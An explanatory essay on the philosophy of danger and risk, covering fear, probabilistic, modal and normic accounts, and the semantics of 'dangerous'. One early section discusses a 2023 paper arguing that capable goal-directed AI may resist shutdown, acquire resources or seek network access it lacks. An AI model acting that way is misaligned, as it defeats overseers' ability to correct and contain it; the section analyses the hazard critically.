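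So it seems best to keep both senses. When people call a thing dangerous, they are describing what it would do across the situations they have in mind, which usually involve ordinary people taking ordinary care. When they say that someone is in danger, they are describing one situation, including details such as the locks, the distances and the person's allergies. Neither sense is more basic for every purpose. For example, someone buying a dog wants to know how it tends to behave, while someone standing in front of it wants to know whether a lead is holding it back.

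### Are some AI systems intrinsically dangerous?

*AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) argues that a cluster of related characteristics, called "Property X", makes an AI system intrinsically more dangerous, apart from who operates it and where. The cluster includes behaving like an agent that pursues goals, planning over long periods, and strategic awareness, which means understanding the world in terms of power and the ability to influence outcomes.

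One argument is that some steps, such as avoiding shutdown and gaining resources, can help with almost any goal. A system that is good at choosing actions to reach a goal could therefore resist shutdown or acquire resources even though its designers never asked for either. That makes the danger a disposition of the system, whatever its task.

Property X is dangerous only when combined with high capability. Matteucci and colleagues compare it to carbon emissions from power generation, which are high when a country both has a lot of generating capacity and gets much of it from fossil fuels. A tiny coal plant does little damage to the climate, and so does a huge wind farm. By analogy, a very capable system with little Property X could still help to discover drugs or design materials.

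Like disaster planners, they divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. They concentrate on the hazard, meaning the properties of the system itself, because they say proposals for regulating AI had mostly dealt with contextual risks such as bias and applied to finished products. If part of the danger is in the system, a regulator can look for it during development, before there is any context to assess.

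To illustrate the idea, they rated some well-known systems themselves:

| System | What it does | Property X in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Predicts the shapes of proteins | None/low |
| Facial recognition | Identifies people from images | None/low |
| ChatGPT | Converses in text | Low/medium |
| CICERO | Plays the negotiation game Diplomacy | Medium |
| Gato | Performs many unrelated tasks, including games | High |

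One problem with the approach is that facial recognition scores near the bottom of the ratings, even though it can be very dangerous to dissidents under an oppressive government. Matteucci and colleagues would accept this, because they deliberately leave out systems that are hazardous only in certain settings. Property X therefore describes only one kind of danger from AI, and a low score doesn't mean that a system is safe.

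The measure is also vague. Matteucci and colleagues concede that Property X has no agreed definition and that nobody can yet measure it directly. They expect experts to give similar ratings, but they offer only their own. They also write that AI systems had so far shown these characteristics only to a very limited extent, which is hard to reconcile with a rating of "high" for Gato.

A deeper objection is that agency may not be intrinsic. Matteucci and colleagues gave ChatGPT a low rating partly because it lacked agency and did no strategic planning. But a language model that only answers questions can carry out long plans once a programmer connects it to tools and runs it in a loop, even if the model itself doesn't change. Perhaps the system that has Property X is the model plus the tools, but then the system includes some of what looked like context. Matteucci and colleagues also accept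 that context can add to intrinsic danger, for example when a system has a network connection or its developer has a poor safety culture.

Defenders of the intrinsic view have a good reply. A glass can't unpack itself and the tiger can't unlock its cage, so their hazard and exposure are more or less independent. But a capable system that seeks power might try to get a network connection it doesn't have. Its exposure would then depend partly on its own dispositions, and calling it safe because of its present surroundings would be misleading. This explains why someone might worry more about what such a system is like than about where it is now, though it doesn't show that any such system exists.

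### Is danger a fact or a value?

We can also ask whether danger is a plain fact, regardless of whether it belongs to a tiger or to a footpath. Philosophers of emotion have discussed this because danger is linked to fear. They call danger the *formal object* of fear, meaning the property that something must have for fear of it to be fitting. So it is fitting to fear a charging boar but not a harmless spider.

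Saying that fear is fitting when its object is frightening explains nothing if "frightening" just means "such that fear of it is fitting". According to Blatter's *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* (2025), the philosopher Christine Tappolet accepts this circularity, while most others try to avoid it by defining danger without mentioning fear.

A circular definition can be defensible. People may be unable to explain what "red" means without mentioning how red things look, yet they still agree that ripe tomatoes are red. But we can usually judge danger without referring to fear. A person with a phobia can learn that a spider is harmless by reading about its venom. The circular definition also doesn't help us judge a new chemical that nobody has any feelings about.

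A related dispute is about whether we can learn from fear that something is dangerous. Supporters of the *reactive theory* think we can't, because a person must first represent a tiger as dangerous, without emotion, and then fear it for that reason. Díaz and Tappolet, in *Reasons for Fear*, think instead that believing a tiger is about to attack can be reason enough to fear it, without a separate judgement that tigers are dangerous. If so, the fear itself may be how someone becomes aware of the danger.

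Much of this argument is about language. Reactive theorists claim that we describe fear, like other responses, as directed *towards* or *at* things, but don't describe perception that way. Díaz and Tappolet searched for such phrases and found "perception directed towards" in use, but found "fear directed towards" mostly in academic writing. The Corpus of Contemporary American English, which has more than a billion words, contained no examples of "fear directed towards", "fear aimed at" or "fear directed at". Reactive theorists also point out that people often explain their fear by saying that something is dangerous. Díaz and Tappolet conclude from corpus analyses and survey data that people also give non-evaluative reasons, such as that a tiger is about to attack.

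This is decent evidence that people needn't think of something *as dangerous* before they fear it, but weaker evidence about danger itself. People leave out what is obvious, such as that being eaten would be bad. A reactive theorist could say that "it's about to attack" already contains the evaluation for anyone who knows about tigers.

To avoid the circle, Blatter treats danger as a probability, greater than zero and less than one, of harm or damage to something valued. This makes danger part fact and part value. Once we have settled what is valuable and what would damage it, the probability of damage doesn't depend on our values. This is close to Grenier and Barton's division between a disposition and a desire. The definition also explains how two people who agree about everything a flood will do to a valley can disagree about whether the flood is a danger, if one of them thinks the valley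 ought to be a wetland.

### Fear of what has already happened

Blatter thinks this definition leads to a paradox. An investor is out for the day when her broker calls to say that the stock market has crashed, and then her phone's battery dies. She panics because she may have just lost all her money. Her fear seems reasonable, but the money is already either gone or safe, so it is unclear what there is a probability of.

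The paradox depends on a distinction between fitting and warranted emotions. If someone has good reason to believe that he has won the lottery but is mistaken, his joy is *warranted*, because it makes sense given what he knows. It isn't *fitting*, because there is nothing to be joyful about. With this in place, there are four claims that can't all be true:

1. Fear is fitting only if it is directed at something dangerous.
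2. Fear is warranted only if the person is justified in thinking that it is fitting.
3. The investor's fear is warranted.
4. Danger is a probability of harm, neither zero nor one, to something of value.

Suppose the probability in claim 4 is an objective chance, meaning how likely the world is to turn out a certain way. The chance that the investor has lost her money is now either zero or one. She knows this, so she knows there is no danger in the sense of claim 4. Then she can't be justified in thinking her fear is fitting, so by claim 2 her fear isn't warranted. This contradicts claim 3.

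If the probability is instead how confident she is, her fear is fitting, but so is a hiker's fear of a harmless animal that he wrongly takes for a dangerous one. If the probability is how confident a person's evidence justifies them in being, the hiker's fear is fitting only if he has good evidence that the animal is dangerous. But then a fitting fear is the same as a warranted one, and we can't say that a reasonable person was afraid of something that wasn't really dangerous.

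One response is to deny claim 3 or to treat fear about the past as a special case. Blatter replies that the same problem would arise for fear about the future. If the world is deterministic, the past and the laws of nature fix everything that will happen, so every future harm also has a chance of zero or one, and no fear would be warranted.

Another way out is to change claim 4. Bordini and Torrengo suggest that a danger is something that *poses* a probability of harm, so the crash can be over while its harm is still to come. The investor may fear not being able to pay her bills next year. Psyche's *When we fear the past we're actually still looking ahead* presents a similar idea, that fear about yesterday is really about tomorrow. This works well for the investor, but less well for someone who hears that a plane has crashed and doesn't know whether his mother was on it. He could be afraid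 of a future without her, but Blatter finds this self-centred. He mainly fears what may have happened to *her*, which is in the past.

Blatter's own solution is to change claim 2. He proposes that fear is warranted when a person's evidence justifies some real degree of confidence that something has caused or will cause harm. He then suggests that the danger fear presents to us is subjective and depends on what we have reason to believe.

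This seems plausible as an account of fear, but less so as an account of danger. If the plane crashed an hour ago and nobody survived, the son can be afraid that his mother was on it, but it would be odd for him to say that she *is in danger*. The natural conclusion is that fear can be fitting without danger, which means giving up claim 1, the claim Blatter considers least controversial.

Determinism is a problem for defining danger as an objective chance, but not much of one for the dispositional account. A glass that will never fall is still fragile in a deterministic world, because it would break in many of the cases where something struck it. A tiger would be dangerous in such a world for the same reason. So any likelihood involved in danger can't just be the chance that the harm will actually happen.

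De Vignemont (2024), in *Fear beyond danger*, questions claim 1 on different grounds. People are less afraid when they feel able to handle a situation, and some react to danger calmly. Either the situation is no longer dangerous for them, or fear responds to something more than danger. She answers that the formal object of fear is the *unsafe*, which depends partly on what the world is like (is the snake dangerous?) and partly on what the person can do about it (is it under control?).

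Someone who thinks that fear tracks danger could answer this by distinguishing the two senses of the word. The snake is dangerous, but an experienced handler isn't in much danger from it, so she is calm. That explains many cases, though perhaps not all. A bomb-disposal officer may be calm while working on a device that has a fair chance of killing her, because she knows what to do next. A passenger on a bumpy flight may be terrified when his chance of dying is minute and there is nothing he can do. We could say that the passenger is mistaken about the danger, but it is hard to say that of the officer, who knows the odds better than anyone. If her calm is fitting, then "dangerous" doesn't mean "fitting to fear", because the bomb is dangerous.

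## What kind of likelihood makes something dangerous?

On the *probabilistic account*, a bad event is riskier the more probable it is. Most writers on risk start from this account, and it is the natural way to read "likelihood" in the definition of danger as the likelihood of a change for the worse. But "probable" has several meanings, and an event can be probable in one sense and not in another.

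### Whose probability?

Suppose a woman is about to drill into a wall of her house in Western Australia, which dates from the 1970s. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, use this example because such a wall may contain asbestos. Imagine that surveyors have tested 100 similar houses nearby and found asbestos in 30 of them. The probability that her wall contains asbestos could mean three things:

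- *Frequency* is how often something turns up in a series of cases. Here it is 30%. It describes the group of houses, and it might be different in another group, such as houses by the same builder.
- *Objective chance* doesn't depend on what anyone knows. The builders either used asbestos fifty years ago or didn't, so the chance is now 1 or 0, as it was in Blatter's example of the investor.
- *Evidential probability* is how strongly a person's evidence supports a claim. If the woman knows only about the survey, it is about 30%. If a laboratory tests a sample of the wall and finds nothing, it drops to nearly zero, although the wall hasn't changed.

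If the wall contains no asbestos, the woman is like the person who met a grass snake in Hansson's example. Before the test, drilling is dangerous on her evidence but harmless in fact. She is still right to wait for the result, because she can only act on what she knows.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, describe the reverse case. In Los Angeles, some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked whether it was risky to put his hand in, he would have said "of course not", but anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was very risky. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that risk is relative to the observer, and that "absolute risk" always turns out to be somebody else's perceived risk.

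The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that two reasoners with the same information must assign the same probabilities, so risk can depend on what a person knows without being a matter of opinion. For example, a man who hears a rattlesnake's rattle and ignores it isn't safe just because he feels safe.

Still, it would be odd to say that the man with the mailbox was in no danger until he saw the snake. Ebert and colleagues can explain this, because they think a judgement about risk always depends on a body of evidence, usually that of the person making it. People who hear the story know about the snake, so they say the man was in danger.

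But the evidence can't include whether the snake would bite, or the probability would again be 1 or 0. When people say someone is in danger, they seem to have in mind a probability based on the important facts of the situation, whether or not the victim knows them, but not on the outcome.

### Three questions instead of one number

Kaplan and Garrick think that someone who asks about a risk is really asking three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. They call each set of answers a *triplet*, made up of a scenario (s), its likelihood (p) and the damage it would do (x). The risk is the full set of triplets:

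R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

Suppose analysts list three possible accidents at a chemical store and assume that no more than one will happen in a year:

| Scenario | Probability in a year | People injured | Probability of at least this many injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 0.1 | 1 | 0.111 |
| Fire | 0.01 | 10 | 0.011 |
| Explosion | 0.001 | 100 | 0.001 |

The last column is the running total of the probabilities, starting from the bottom row. Plotting it against the number of injuries gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a *risk curve*.

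The expected number of injuries at the store is 0.1 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.3 a year. A workshop with a 0.3 probability that one person will cut a hand, and no chance of anything worse, has the same expected number. But the workshop is nearly three times as likely to injure someone, and only the store could injure a hundred people. Both differences appear in the triplets but not in the expected value. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick say that risk is probability *and* consequence, and call "probability times consequence" misleading.

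The damage can also have more than one dimension. For a 1,000-mile train shipment of spent nuclear fuel, one table gives separate probabilities for different numbers of people and different doses of radiation. The probability that an accident gives at least one person the smallest dose in the table is about 1 in 85,000. For at least a thousand people and a dose a thousand times larger, it is about 1 in 380,000.

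But curves are harder to rank than single numbers. The curves for the store and the workshop cross, so the definition doesn't determine which place is more dangerous. People have to decide how much worse one large accident is than many small ones. This may be why expected values remain popular.

### Could it easily happen?

The likelihoods in the triplets are still probabilities. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard thinks risk depends on a different kind of likelihood, namely how *easily* something could happen.

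An article in The Philosophers' Magazine argues that Alex Honnold's climb up the rock face of El Capitan without ropes was so risky because he could easily have died, even though his death was improbable. Honnold is the best in the world at this kind of climbing and had trained for it all his life, so he was unlikely to fall. But if he had put a foot slightly wrong, he would have died.

Pritchard's *modal account* makes this more precise with *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could have been. A world is close to ours if little would have to change to get there. The risk of an event depends on the closest world in which it happens, and the closer that world is, the greater the risk. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, had already argued that safety has a modal structure, not a probabilistic one.

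Pritchard supports the account with two imaginary cases. In each, an evil scientist has hidden a bomb in a populated area, and nobody can find it in time.

- The *lottery bomb* explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the next national lottery draw.
- The *horse-race bomb* explodes only if three things happen. The weakest horse in the Grand National must win by at least ten furlongs (about two kilometres), the worst team left in the FA Cup must beat the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen of England must spontaneously speak a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech.

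Pritchard stipulates that the odds against an explosion are about 14 million to one in both cases, so on the probabilistic account the risks are equal. He thinks the lottery bomb is clearly far riskier, because it would explode if a few coloured balls fell differently, while much more would have to change for the horse-race bomb to explode.

Ebert and colleagues tested whether other people agree. They recruited native English speakers in the UK online, left out one person with a background in philosophy, and gave the remaining 105 almost exactly Pritchard's wording. When asked which situation they would prefer, 55 chose the horse-race bomb, 17 chose the lottery bomb and 33 had no clear preference. But most said the risk of an explosion was the same in both cases, and about a third thought the lottery bomb was riskier. Even among those who preferred the horse-race bomb, 38% judged the risks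 equal.

So people tend to share Pritchard's preference but not his judgement about risk. The survey isn't decisive, because respondents read that the odds were identical and some may have just repeated this. But it does show that the difference in risk is less clear than Pritchard claims.

Ebert and colleagues also suggest several reasons why someone might prefer the horse-race bomb even if risk is just probability:

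- The lottery result is easier to imagine. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge an event more probable when they can easily imagine or recall it.
- People like to bet on subjects they know. Someone who follows sport may feel more comfortable relying on a football result than on a lottery machine.
- The odds of a lottery are certain, while the odds of the Queen speaking Polish are guesswork. In one experiment, some people who could only lose or break even preferred the bet with the less certain odds.
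- Respondents may not have believed the odds. A bookmaker quoted Ebert and colleagues 5,000 to 1 on a ten-goal upset like Pritchard's. Three independent events at those odds would all happen about once in 125 billion tries, so the horse-race bomb would be far safer than Pritchard says.

Hirvelä and Paterson (2024) reply in *A unified theory of risk* that people usually rely on mental shortcuts when they don't know the relevant facts, whereas here they know the probabilities and still feel a difference. This is a fair answer to the point about imagination, but not to the one about the bookmaker's odds, because someone who doubts the stated probability doesn't accept that the two bombs are equally likely to explode.

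### When the bad thing actually happens

More seriously, the modal account implies that whatever actually happens was at maximal risk of happening, because no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. If the wall in Western Australia contains asbestos, the risk that it does is as high as it could be, and if it doesn't, the risk is lower. The woman with the drill therefore can't judge that the risk is low without presupposing that there is no asbestos, and if she knew that, she wouldn't need to think about risk.

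O'Sullivan and Mace (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering Risk*, add a neighbour with the same kind of house and the same evidence. Only one of the two walls contains asbestos. On the modal account, one neighbour faces a greater risk than the other, although they should obviously take the same precautions.

Pritchard replies by distinguishing the actual risk from a reasonable assessment of it. The neighbours can reasonably make the same assessment, and one of them will be wrong, as people often are about objective features of the world. But Martin Smith has a good answer, which O'Sullivan and Mace report. On the modal account, it is reasonable to judge that the risk of asbestos is low only if it is also reasonable to judge that there isn't any. But someone who has no idea which wall contains asbestos should still be able to make a useful judgement that the risk is low.

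Hirvelä's *Metaphysics of risk and luck* illustrates the problem with a lottery of a million tickets. Yen buys 999,999 of them and Triss buys the last one, which wins. Because Yen actually lost, the modal account implies that her risk of losing was maximal, and greater than Triss's. It also implies that buying all those tickets did nothing to reduce her risk, which is hard to believe.

The modal account seems more useful as a description of close calls. A driver who misses a lorry by a few centimetres can truthfully say that he nearly died, whatever the statistics for that road. But closeness alone doesn't explain why Honnold's climb would have been even more dangerous for an office worker. It would take very little for either of them to fall, but the office worker would obviously fall more often, and the magazine article accepts that probability matters too.

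### Would it need explaining?

Ebert and colleagues propose a *normic account*, on which a bad event is riskier the more normal it would be, given the evidence. An event is abnormal in this sense if it would need some special explanation, not if it is merely infrequent. When a car fails to start and its owner says "that's not normal", she means that there must be a reason, such as a dead battery.

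Any six lottery numbers are as normal as any others, since some set has to come up, but a ten-goal upset or a royal speaking a sentence in Polish would need explaining. So the lottery bomb is riskier on the normic account too. But this account avoids the problem with actual events, because abnormal things sometimes happen. O'Sullivan and Mace give the example of a partner who left work on time to catch a reliable train. The risk that she missed it is low, even if she did miss it.

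Two legal cases retold by Hirvelä and Paterson give the account some support. In one, a bus injures a pedestrian and nobody sees whose it was, but the Blue Bus Company runs 75% of the buses on that street. In the other, the companies have equal shares of the traffic, and the pedestrian, whose testimony is 75% reliable, says that a Blue Bus vehicle hit her. The company is equally likely to be responsible in both cases, yet many people would hold it liable only on the testimony. If the witness were wrong, there would have to be some explanation, such as bad light, but no explanation would be needed if the bus in the first case belonged to a smaller company. The risk of blaming the wrong company is therefore higher, in the normic sense, when the court has only the statistics. But fairness might also explain the reaction, since a court that relied on market share would make the biggest company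 pay for every accident involving an unidentified bus.

Ebert and colleagues point out a weakness in their own account. They imagine another lottery bomb, which explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 come up, a chance of about one in a billion.

| | Odds against an explosion | Could it easily happen? | Would it need explaining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery bomb, numbers up to 49 | 14 million to one | Yes | No |
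| Horse-race bomb | 14 million to one | No | Yes |
| Lottery bomb, numbers up to 99 | About a billion to one | Yes | No |

On both the modal and normic accounts, the two lottery bombs are equally risky, and the one with billion-to-one odds is riskier than the horse-race bomb. But anyone who had to live near one of the lottery bombs would surely choose the one with longer odds.

Hirvelä and Paterson also object that an event can need explaining even when someone knows it will happen. A dry spaghetti noodle bent from both ends always breaks into three or more pieces, which reportedly puzzled the physicist Richard Feynman. A person who has broken hundreds of noodles knows the next one will do the same but may have no idea why. If whatever needs explaining is low risk, then the risk of the noodle breaking into three or more pieces is low, even though she knows it will happen.

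The same objection applies to real dangers. Suppose every patient who takes a new drug collapses, and no doctor can say why. The drug is plainly dangerous before anyone explains the collapses. A defender of the normic account could reply that, once the pattern is known, a patient who didn't collapse would need explaining. That seems right, but it brings normality closer to frequency, and Ebert and colleagues wanted to keep the two separate.

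### One kind of likelihood or several?

Ebert and colleagues suggest keeping both probability and normality as legitimate ways of making the ordinary notion of risk precise. The probabilistic account distinguishes the two lottery bombs, while the normic account distinguishes the lottery bomb from the horse-race bomb and fits the way courts check each element of a crime separately. If Ebert and colleagues are right, the third of respondents who thought the lottery bomb was riskier may have been judging something other than probability, rather than making a mistake about it.

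Hirvelä and Paterson object that this leaves people without a way to choose between the two notions, or to calculate a risk that involves both. Suppose a safety inspector finds that one fault is more probable and another would be more normal. Knowing that there are two kinds of risk doesn't help her decide which to repair first.

O'Sullivan and Mace try to provide a principle by asking what people need a concept of risk for. They answer that it helps people make decisions that avoid bad outcomes when they are uncertain. In their view, risk is a single concept whose form in typical cases explains the different forms it takes in less typical ones. They keep the modal account as one of these forms and find it especially useful in the theory of knowledge.

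Hirvelä and Paterson prefer a *unified theory*, which combines the closeness of possible worlds with the proportion of them in which something happens. Their example has five worlds, with scores for similarity to the actual world of 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. The world that scores 1 is the actual one. The scores add up to 3, and dividing each score by 3 gives that world's weight. The risk of an accident is the total weight of the worlds where it happens:

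- If it happens in the two worlds that score 0.7, the risk is 1.4 / 3, or about 0.47.
- If it happens in the worlds that score 0.5 and 0.1, the risk is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2.
- If it happens only in the actual world, the risk is 1 / 3, or about 0.33.

In each of the first two cases, the accident happens in two of the five possible worlds, but it is riskier when those worlds are closer to the actual one. An accident that actually happens no longer counts as maximally risky. A lottery with longer odds is less risky because fewer of the possible draws set off the bomb.

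The theory doesn't fully solve the problem of the two neighbours, though. It gives the actual world the largest weight, so the neighbour whose wall contains asbestos still faces a higher risk than the other, even though the evidence is the same for both. It is also unclear how anyone would decide whether a world scores 0.6 or 0.7.

Another worry is that Hirvelä and Paterson's unified theory is just the probabilistic account under another name, since its risk scores obey the standard rules of probability. They answer that their theory also requires closer worlds to get more weight. *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk* (2026), a reply published in *Synthese*, defends a reinterpreted normic theory and argues that the unified theory is very similar to the probabilistic one and may share its shortcomings. The charge of similarity seems fair, because a theory that assigns weights to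 possibilities and adds them up is a theory of probability with a particular view about where the weights come from.

### A danger with no track record

Suppose a spacecraft brings back a sealed container of soil from a distant moon that may have life. Scientists want to open it, but some worry that it holds a microbe that could infect people. Nobody has ever opened such a container.

We can't use frequency to judge the danger, because there are no past cases to count. We could count similar cases instead, but the answer would depend on which ones we chose. For example, rocks from our own Moon have a reassuring record, while species that people have carried to new continents have a much worse one.

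There may be an objective chance of an infection, but it depends on what is in the soil, which nobody knows. The modal account has the same difficulty. If the soil contains a dangerous microbe, an infection could easily happen, perhaps through a torn glove. If it doesn't, the nearest world with an infection is one where life on that moon took a different course. The modal account can still help the laboratory's designers. Hirvelä notes that, on this view, good risk management means pushing bad possibilities further away, and a second pair of gloves does this whatever the soil contains. But the scientists can't use the account to determine whether opening the container is a high or low risk. They can't use the unified theory either, because applying it also requires knowing what the actual world is like.

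The normic account can be applied here, since it depends on evidence. A biologist might say that a microbe that had never encountered an animal would need a special explanation for being able to infect one, so the risk is low. But almost anything unprecedented would need explaining, so the account will tend to underrate new dangers just because they are new. It also only ranks risks. The scientists need to know *how* unlikely an infection is, because a one-in-a-hundred chance of a pandemic would be a reason to keep the container shut and a one-in-a-trillion chance might not be.

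Evidential probability can give the scientists a number for how likely the event is, even though they have never seen it happen. They can reason from what they know about microbes, immune systems and laboratory accidents. Kaplan and Garrick describe probability as the science of handling the *lack* of data, and say there is nothing else to use when data are insufficient.

Kaplan and Garrick also have to allow for accidents that nobody has thought of. A critic of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study had complained that any list of scenarios is incomplete, however carefully people compile it. They respond by adding a category called "other" and asking what probability it deserves. They say there is always at least one piece of evidence, that nothing in this category has happened yet, or it would already be on the list. This is good evidence about an aircraft after thousands of uneventful flights,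 but almost none about a container that nobody has opened.

Kaplan and Garrick also point out that every alternative has its own unforeseen scenarios, so an incomplete list is not in itself a reason to reject a plan. They are right, but one plan's list may be missing more than another's. Leaving the container sealed in a vault could also go wrong in unexpected ways, but people have much more experience with vaults than with alien soil.

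So we can still use evidential probability to judge the danger, but perhaps not very firmly. Jaynes's ideal reasoners would agree on a number if they had the same information, but of two real biologists who had read the same papers, one might say one in a thousand and the other one in ten million. Kaplan and Garrick would show this disagreement by drawing a family of risk curves instead of one. The scientists could then look for a test that would bring the curves closer together, such as exposing human cells to a few sealed grains, before anyone opened the rest.

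## Is danger a matter of degree, or is there a line?

Even a slight danger is a danger, but something can carry a slight danger without being dangerous. Most people would agree that using a staircase carries some danger, but they wouldn't call the staircase dangerous unless it was steep, dark or rotten. So danger might exist in any degree, however small, while "dangerous" applies only above some line. Linguists have tests for whether an adjective has a line like this and whether the line moves.

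### "Tall", "bent" and "dangerous"

In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, Kennedy and McNally divide adjectives that come in degrees into two groups. *Relative* adjectives, such as "tall", have a standard that depends on the comparison. A man of 1.85 metres is tall for a jockey but not for a basketball player. *Absolute* adjectives, such as "bent" and "straight", have a standard at one end of a scale. A rod is bent if it has any bend, and straight only if it has none. One rod can still be more bent than another, so an adjective can come in degrees and also have a fixed line.

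If "dangerous" works like "bent", which applies to anything with even a slight bend, then stairs, baths and teaspoons are all dangerous, because each has some chance of hurting someone. If it works like "tall", the threshold depends on the comparison, and a ski run could be dangerous by the standards of a family resort but not by those of an expert one.

Three of Kennedy and McNally's tests help to decide between these readings:

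- *Denial.* It is a contradiction to say that a door isn't open but is ajar, because any gap makes it open. It isn't a contradiction to say that Sam isn't tall but is a normal height for his age. It also seems fine to say that the stairs aren't dangerous, although someone could fall down them.
- *Comparison.* If the floor is wetter than the worktop, the floor is wet. But if one rod is longer than another, neither has to be long. A bath is more dangerous than a sofa, and this doesn't make baths dangerous.
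- *"Very".* People don't usually say that a door is "very open", but "very expensive" is fine, and so is "very dangerous".

All three tests suggest that "dangerous" works like "tall". Kennedy and McNally don't apply them to "dangerous", so the results here come from applying their method and depend on how the sentences sound to English speakers.

Kennedy and McNally do discuss "dangerous" in a fourth test. "The treatment is completely safe" sounds natural, while "completely dangerous" sounds odd. They infer that the scale ends on the safe side, where there is no danger, but has no end on the other. The scale for "tall" and "short" has no ends, since nobody is completely tall or short. Adjectives whose scale has an end usually take that end as their standard, so "dangerous" would mean "involving any danger at all". But Kennedy and McNally accept that there are exceptions, and "dangerous" seems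 to be one.

### Not safe, but not dangerous

Rotstein and Winter, in *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives*, observe that "slightly dangerous" sounds better than "slightly safe", and "almost safe" better than "almost dangerous". They explain this by saying that a thing is safe only if it has no more than the "zero degree of danger" for the context. The line for "dangerous" is at the same point by default, but the context can move it up.

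The zero also depends on context. In Rotstein and Winter's example, someone getting dressed would call a piece of cloth clean if it had no visible spots, but a nurse who wanted to use it as a bandage would call it clean only if it was sterile. Likewise, a stepladder could be safe in a decorator's van but not in a nursery. The ISO/IEC definition of safety is similar, since it also allows a safe product to carry some risk.

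In an experiment reported in *Scale structure*, Frazier, Clifton and Stolterfoht asked 60 students to judge quickly whether sentences were acceptable. The sentences used 16 pairs of adjectives, such as "safe" and "dangerous" for a building. Without "slightly", the students accepted about 85% of the sentences, both for words like "dangerous" or "dirty" and for words like "safe" or "clean". With "slightly" or "a little", they accepted 82.5% of the sentences with words like "dangerous", but only 57% of those with words like "safe". These figures are averages over all the pairs, so "safe" and "dangerous" may not fit the pattern exactly.

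The experiment supports the distinction between the two types, but it doesn't show that any danger at all makes a thing dangerous. In Rotstein and Winter's theory, "slightly dangerous" means just past the line for "dangerous", wherever that line is.

Something can be "not safe, but not dangerous", at least when the context allows a gap between the two. Rotstein and Winter describe a bumpy road that is "certainly not safe" but that a careful driver could cope with, and they call it "almost dangerous". If both words had their line at zero danger, any road that was not safe would be dangerous.

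Listeners may not notice the gap between "not safe" and "dangerous" unless someone points it out. Alexandropoulou and Gotzner, in *Negation, polarity and scale structure*, found that people take "not clean" to mean "dirty". If "not safe" works the same way, an inspector who says a bridge is not safe, meaning only that she can't vouch for it, will leave people thinking it is dangerous.

On balance, the tests support a scale that starts at no danger, with a movable line for "dangerous" somewhere above that point. Kennedy and McNally also show that one adjective can have both kinds of standard. A plate is dry only if it has no water on it, but a region can be dry even if it sometimes rains there. "Dangerous" may be similar. A parent who asks whether anything in a baby's cot is dangerous probably wants to hear about even a slight danger, but someone who asks whether skiing is dangerous doesn't.

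### When does a bridge stop being dangerous?

Even when the context is fixed, it is hard to say where the line is. Consider this argument about rope bridges:

1. A bridge that kills 100,000 of every million people who cross it is dangerous.
2. If a bridge is dangerous, then a bridge that kills one fewer person per million is also dangerous.
3. Therefore, a bridge that never kills anyone is dangerous.

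Applying the second step 100,000 times gives the conclusion. Philosophers call this kind of argument a *sorites*, from the Greek word for a heap, because the original version removes grains from a heap of sand. Frazier and colleagues give a version about coffee. A $5 cup is expensive, and taking a cent off the price of an expensive cup never makes it cheap, so free coffee is expensive.

They also point out that the problem doesn't arise for absolute adjectives. If "dangerous" meant "at all dangerous", the second step would be false for the last death, because removing it would leave a bridge with no danger. This solution is neat, but it would count practically every real bridge as dangerous.

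If "dangerous" is relative, the second step must contain some other mistake. Timothy Williamson thinks vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know, so one particular death per million would make the difference between a bridge that is dangerous and one that isn't. Others think some bridges are borderline cases, neither clearly dangerous nor clearly not, and that the second step seems true only because no single death per million separates the clearly dangerous bridges from those that clearly aren't.

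Either way, the argument allows for a difference between dangerous bridges and other bridges. By any ordinary standard, a bridge that kills one in ten people who cross it is dangerous, and one that kills one in a billion isn't. But an engineer who needs an exact pass mark can't get it from the meaning of the word "dangerous".

### Which danger is greater?

The bridges differ only in how many people they kill, so they are easy to rank. Real dangers also differ in how severe the harm would be, how many people it could reach and whether anyone could undo it. One danger is clearly greater than another if it is worse in all these respects, but often each is worse in some respect.

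Suppose a town has a polluted beach, which makes swimmers ill every summer, and an old dam, which will probably hold but would destroy a neighbourhood if it didn't. A consultant scores each danger out of 10:

| | Polluted beach | Old dam |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 9 | 1 |
| Severity | 2 | 9 |
| Reach | 5 | 6 |
| Irreversibility | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 17 | 25 |
| Total if probability counts three times | 35 | 27 |

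The dam ranks as more dangerous if every score counts equally, but the beach does if probability counts three times as much. The scores don't determine which weights to use. Sassoon's *Tests of scale structure theory in dimensional and multidimensional adjectives* describes a view on which two people can disagree about whether something is safe because they weigh the dimensions of safety differently, without either being provably wrong.

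The fact that people can say "more dangerous" doesn't guarantee a complete ranking, so there may be no correct set of weights to find. *The Scale Structure of Moral Adjectives* raises the same worry about "good", which has a comparative even though many philosophers doubt that every pair of options can be ranked.

Suppose a resident thinks that neither the beach nor the dam is more dangerous. If she thought they were exactly equal, one extra case of stomach illness a year at the beach should make her think the beach is more dangerous, but it probably wouldn't. This suggests that the two dangers have no exact order, although there may be one that she is just unsure of.

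Adding up scores can also hide a serious danger. Suppose a car scores 1 out of 1 for its steering, tyres, lights and seat belts, but 0.1 for its brakes. Its average score is fairly high, at 0.82. Multiplying the scores instead gives 0.1, which is a better guide to whether anyone should drive the car. Sassoon makes a similar point about health, where one life-threatening disease is enough to make a person unhealthy however well the rest of the body works.

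She also argues that "safe" often means safe in every respect. People can conclude that a neighbourhood isn't safe if they know it has some big enough danger, even if they don't know what the danger is. But a neighbourhood with some robberies can still be safe if they are rare enough. Being dangerous in one respect seems to be enough to make something dangerous, so a factory that might explode is dangerous even if its handrails are safe.

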